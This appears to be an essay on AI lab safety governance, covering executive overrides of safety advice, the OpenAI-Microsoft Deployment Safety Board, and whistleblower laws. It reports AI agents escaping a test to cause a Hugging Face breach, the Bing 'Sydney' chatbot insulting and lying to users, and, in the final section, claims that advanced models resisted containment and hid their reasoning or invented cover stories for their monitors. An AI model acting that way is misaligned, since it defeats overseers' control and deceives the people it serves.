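Gioino (2026) notes in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. Testing without safeguards can be reasonable, because safeguards can hide what a model is capable of. But "intentionally" means only that the safeguards weren't off by accident. To tell whether OpenAI had accepted the risk, an outsider would need to know whether anyone had considered that the agents might escape, and what they had expected to stop them.

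Written probability estimates also let an auditor check an executive's judgement over time, which is much harder if she only writes "acceptable risk". Suppose she overrules 40 warnings in two years, and each time writes that there is a 5% chance of a serious problem. About two problems should follow. If six do, she was either unlucky or too optimistic. If her estimates were accurate, six or more problems would occur only about 1.4% of the time, assuming the cases are independent.

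OpenAI's written justification for accepting a model's risks draws on advice from its Safety Advisory Group and outside experts "as available and appropriate", but its Frontier Governance Framework doesn't require leaders to respond separately to advice they reject. The public may not see such a response anyway. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

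### Should executives have the last word?

The first argument for leaving the decision with executives is accountability. The board knows whom to blame for a bad launch if the chief executive approves every one, but if five departments can each block a launch, each can say that the others should have stopped it.

Executives also have to weigh risks that a specialist may never see. The new chatbot might fix a security flaw in the current version, for example, and delaying it to repair the Yoruba filter would leave that flaw open for another month. Safety specialists have their own biases too, since a biologist may be blamed for missing a pathogen but rarely for a delay that turns out to be unnecessary.

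False alarms are a serious problem when many people have a veto. Suppose two of 100 launches are dangerous, and a reviewer blocks a dangerous launch 60% of the time and a safe one 5% of the time. One reviewer would block about one dangerous launch and five safe ones of those 100. Five reviewers who judge independently and each have a veto would block 99% of the dangerous launches (1 − 0.4⁵), but also 23% of the safe ones (1 − 0.95⁵), or about 22 launches.

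However, executives have a conflict of interest, because they gain from a launch while much of the harm from a bad one falls on other people. Accountability is also weaker if nobody outside the company knows about the warning, since the public can hardly hold a chief executive responsible for ignoring six transcripts it has never heard of.

The false-alarm argument is also much weaker against a temporary stop. If each of those 22 mistaken vetoes held up a launch for three days while somebody checked the evidence, the company would lose 66 days in total but wouldn't have to cancel any launches. The executive could still make the final decision, but only after the check.

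### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft said the board's procedures dated from 2021 and that the companies had used them for several models, including GPT-4. Former directors, reporters and a former executive have since described times when someone bypassed the board or gave a misleading account of its decisions.

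In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India. OpenAI had advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the safety board's clearance, according to a New Yorker investigation cited by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. Fortune (2023) reports that on 23 November a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the messages were genuine, but they resembled those that disturbed users after the new Bing launched the following February.

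OpenAI also urged Microsoft to move slowly with that launch and warned that making the chatbot less erratic could take time, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Techyes summarizes. Microsoft launched the chatbot anyway, and within days users found that it could insult and lie to them.

OpenAI's directors seem to have known little of this. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes an excerpt from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter. In winter 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the safety board had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors about the test in India. Another director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally after a board meeting.

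A later dispute concerned whether a new model needed a review at all. In a video deposition played in May 2026 during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the model to skip the safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati answered "no". According to Hagey, the model was GPT-4 Turbo, and when Murati checked with OpenAI's top lawyer, he said he had given no such clearance.

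### How Microsoft and Altman answered

Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in India, but later confirmed it. It defended its preparations for the Bing launch more firmly. Semafor quotes the company's president, Brad Smith, as saying that researchers, policy experts and engineers had worked together to study the chatbot's potential harms. This could be true even if Microsoft skipped the safety board for the earlier test.

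Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed Altman's brief removal in November 2023 and concluded that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety. That conclusion doesn't rebut Toner's claim, because the old board could have fired Altman for other reasons and still have received wrong information about safety reviews. Tech Brew notes that the law firm's review produced no written report, so nobody outside can check how the firm dealt with the safety board.

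Altman may not have known about the India test when he briefed the directors. Madhyamam reports that nobody had disclosed it to OpenAI's leadership at the time, although somebody at OpenAI must have known enough to advise against it. He may also have misunderstood what the lawyers said about GPT-4 Turbo, and Harrison Dupré's article contains no reply from him on that point. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman accused Musk in his testimony of wanting to control OpenAI. Musk and Murati both have an interest in the dispute, because each now runs a rival AI company. But Murati testified under oath, and her account matches Hagey's earlier reporting. The two may not be independent, because Murati could have been Hagey's source.

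None of this proves that Altman meant to deceive anyone. Even an honest chief executive can misremember which of three features a committee approved, and a director who hears about the committee's decisions only from him can't catch the mistake. The directors could fire Altman, but they had no reliable list of what the safety board had approved.

An easy remedy would have been for the safety board to send each ruling straight to the directors, since three rulings would fit in a short email. The safety board should also have decided for itself whether a new model needed its review, because anyone who wants to launch quickly has a reason to hope it doesn't.

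### Four remedies compared

If the executive reads the Yoruba report and launches anyway, four kinds of protection could still make a difference.

| Remedy | What it could do in the Yoruba case | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A written reason for rejecting advice | The executive has to explain herself to the red-teamer before the launch | The reason is vague, or nobody independent reads it |
| A right to block or stop | The head of biological safety keeps the chatbot switched off in Yoruba | Staff are afraid to use the right, or use it too often |
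| Direct access to the board | The head of biological safety takes the dispute to directors without asking the chief executive | Directors meet after the launch, or hear the rest of the facts only from the chief executive |
| Protected disclosure outside | An employee tells a regulator without losing their job | The regulator acts too slowly, or the law doesn't cover the person or the danger |

Requiring an executive to write down her reason for going ahead is the least burdensome option, and it leaves her free to decide. It works best when she is busy or careless, because she may realize while writing that she has no good reason. An executive who already knows exactly what she is risking can write one paragraph and go ahead.

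Offshore oil companies have more experience than AI developers with a right to stop work. Since 2013, US rules have required them to let anyone on an offshore platform, including contractors, stop work that poses an immediate danger. Each company must also name one person with ultimate authority over the work, so that everyone knows who can restart it. A contract red-teamer would have much more influence at an AI lab with a similar rule.

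A right to stop unsafe work doesn't help if people explain the danger away. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, had told its workers to interrupt unsafe operations. On 20 April 2010, a pressure test gave worrying results, but the crew accepted a mistaken explanation and kept working. The well blew out later that day, killing 11 people.

Staff with access to the board can take a dispute to people who outrank the chief executive, but the board may be unable to enforce its decision. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft intervened, and Altman was back within days. Delaying one launch is easier than replacing a chief executive, but directors who remember that week may still hesitate to oppose a popular leader.

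Going outside the company is the riskiest option for the employee. In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees brought 17% of them to light. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had lost their job, left under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. These are the employees' own claims, and the study covers only cases that became public, so it leaves out people whose employers quietly fixed the problem. The figure still helps explain why most people try everything else first.

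### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act, to a manager, the state attorney general or federal authorities. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company must keep it from that person.

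The quarterly rule fixes part of what went wrong at OpenAI in 2022, because directors no longer depend on the chief executive to mention a concern. But a model could still launch and cause harm before the next update.

The act also covers few people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This excludes contract red-teamers and engineers on a chatbot team who notice a safety gap.

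The danger must also be very large. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, object that safety disclosures qualify only if the risk involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A pathogen could easily do that much harm, but an employee who saw GPT-4o encouraging people's delusions might have struggled to show that the risk was that large.

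| Law or code | Who can use it | What they can report | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who work on critical safety risks | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A breach of the law, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety | In force |
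| New York's RAISE Act | No separate protection for whistleblowers | Developers themselves must report safety incidents to the state | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | Applies to the AI Act since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Staff of developers that signed it | Severe risks from the most advanced models | In use, but voluntary |

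New York's general whistleblower law would help the red-teamer more than the RAISE Act, the state's new AI law. Legislators dropped a section on whistleblowers from the RAISE Act before passing it. The general law covers individual contractors and doesn't require them to show that anyone broke the law, though they usually have to try to warn the company before going to the authorities.

Under the EU Code of Practice, developers assign responsibility for managing severe risks at every level, including to a body that oversees those risks and to people who check that the controls work. Developers should also promise not to retaliate against staff who report such risks to the authorities, and remind staff of their rights every year. The European Commission's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports through a secure website since November 2025. This gives an employee in Dublin a clearer route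 to a regulator than many employees in San Francisco have.

The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed a similar measure as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time with protection for contractors. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. None of these was law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

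Grassley's bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this matters because many AI risks are not yet illegal. They give the example of an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face breach and told the government. It is unclear whether current federal law would have protected that employee.

There is hardly any public evidence of how often AI workers have used these laws. California's attorney general doesn't have to publish the first summary of reports until 2027. The EU's protection had applied to the AI Act for only four months by December 2026.

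### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Much of what the public knows about AI workers' warnings comes from people who left or lost their jobs. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo risked almost $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 after three years and warned about AI in posts that 100 million people saw. Within a month, the speaker of New York's city council had asked him to testify while the council considered new AI rules (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026).

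In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues write that she had also raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her dismissal had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is true.

OpenAI's firing of three researchers in October led to a similar dispute. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, and described that communication as part of his work. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) adds that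 Wang had accidentally opened an executive's e-mail because of an IT error and reported it within minutes. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organizations.

Koch argues that the firings show why companies can't police themselves. Days before the firings, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord in which developers promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't show what the researchers shared or whether they had permission. Koch and his co-authors help AI whistleblowers, so they are more likely to hear from people with a grievance than from satisfied employees. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism without publishing anything confidential by letting someone independent examine the evidence.

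SB 53 makes such cases easier for the employees it covers to win. If they show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. But the act protects reports to a manager or a government, so it might not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR even if they concerned a catastrophic danger.

### Staff who doubt that the next models can be released

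In November 2026, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that some models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models.

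Several employees feared that executives would put profit first, or felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. But the executives seem to know about the risks in general. Altman had publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development, and Anthropic's alignment lead had warned that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. The disagreement seems mostly about what to do about the risks, which better reporting can't resolve.

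OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and pointed out that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security. These are reasonable answers, but neither company said which test result would lead it to withhold a model from the public. The employees' claims are just as hard to assess, because the employees were anonymous and Mills does not say which models failed which tests. Two dozen people could also be a small minority of those who work on the models.

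Some of Mills's sources want companies to keep their most powerful models internal and sell only what the models produce, such as scientific results. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face breach supports this, since unreleased models carried it out. Keeping models internal would also remove the public launch, the decision with the most written rules. The red-teamer would then have to get her report to whoever approves internal use, and far fewer people outside the company would learn whether anyone had listened.
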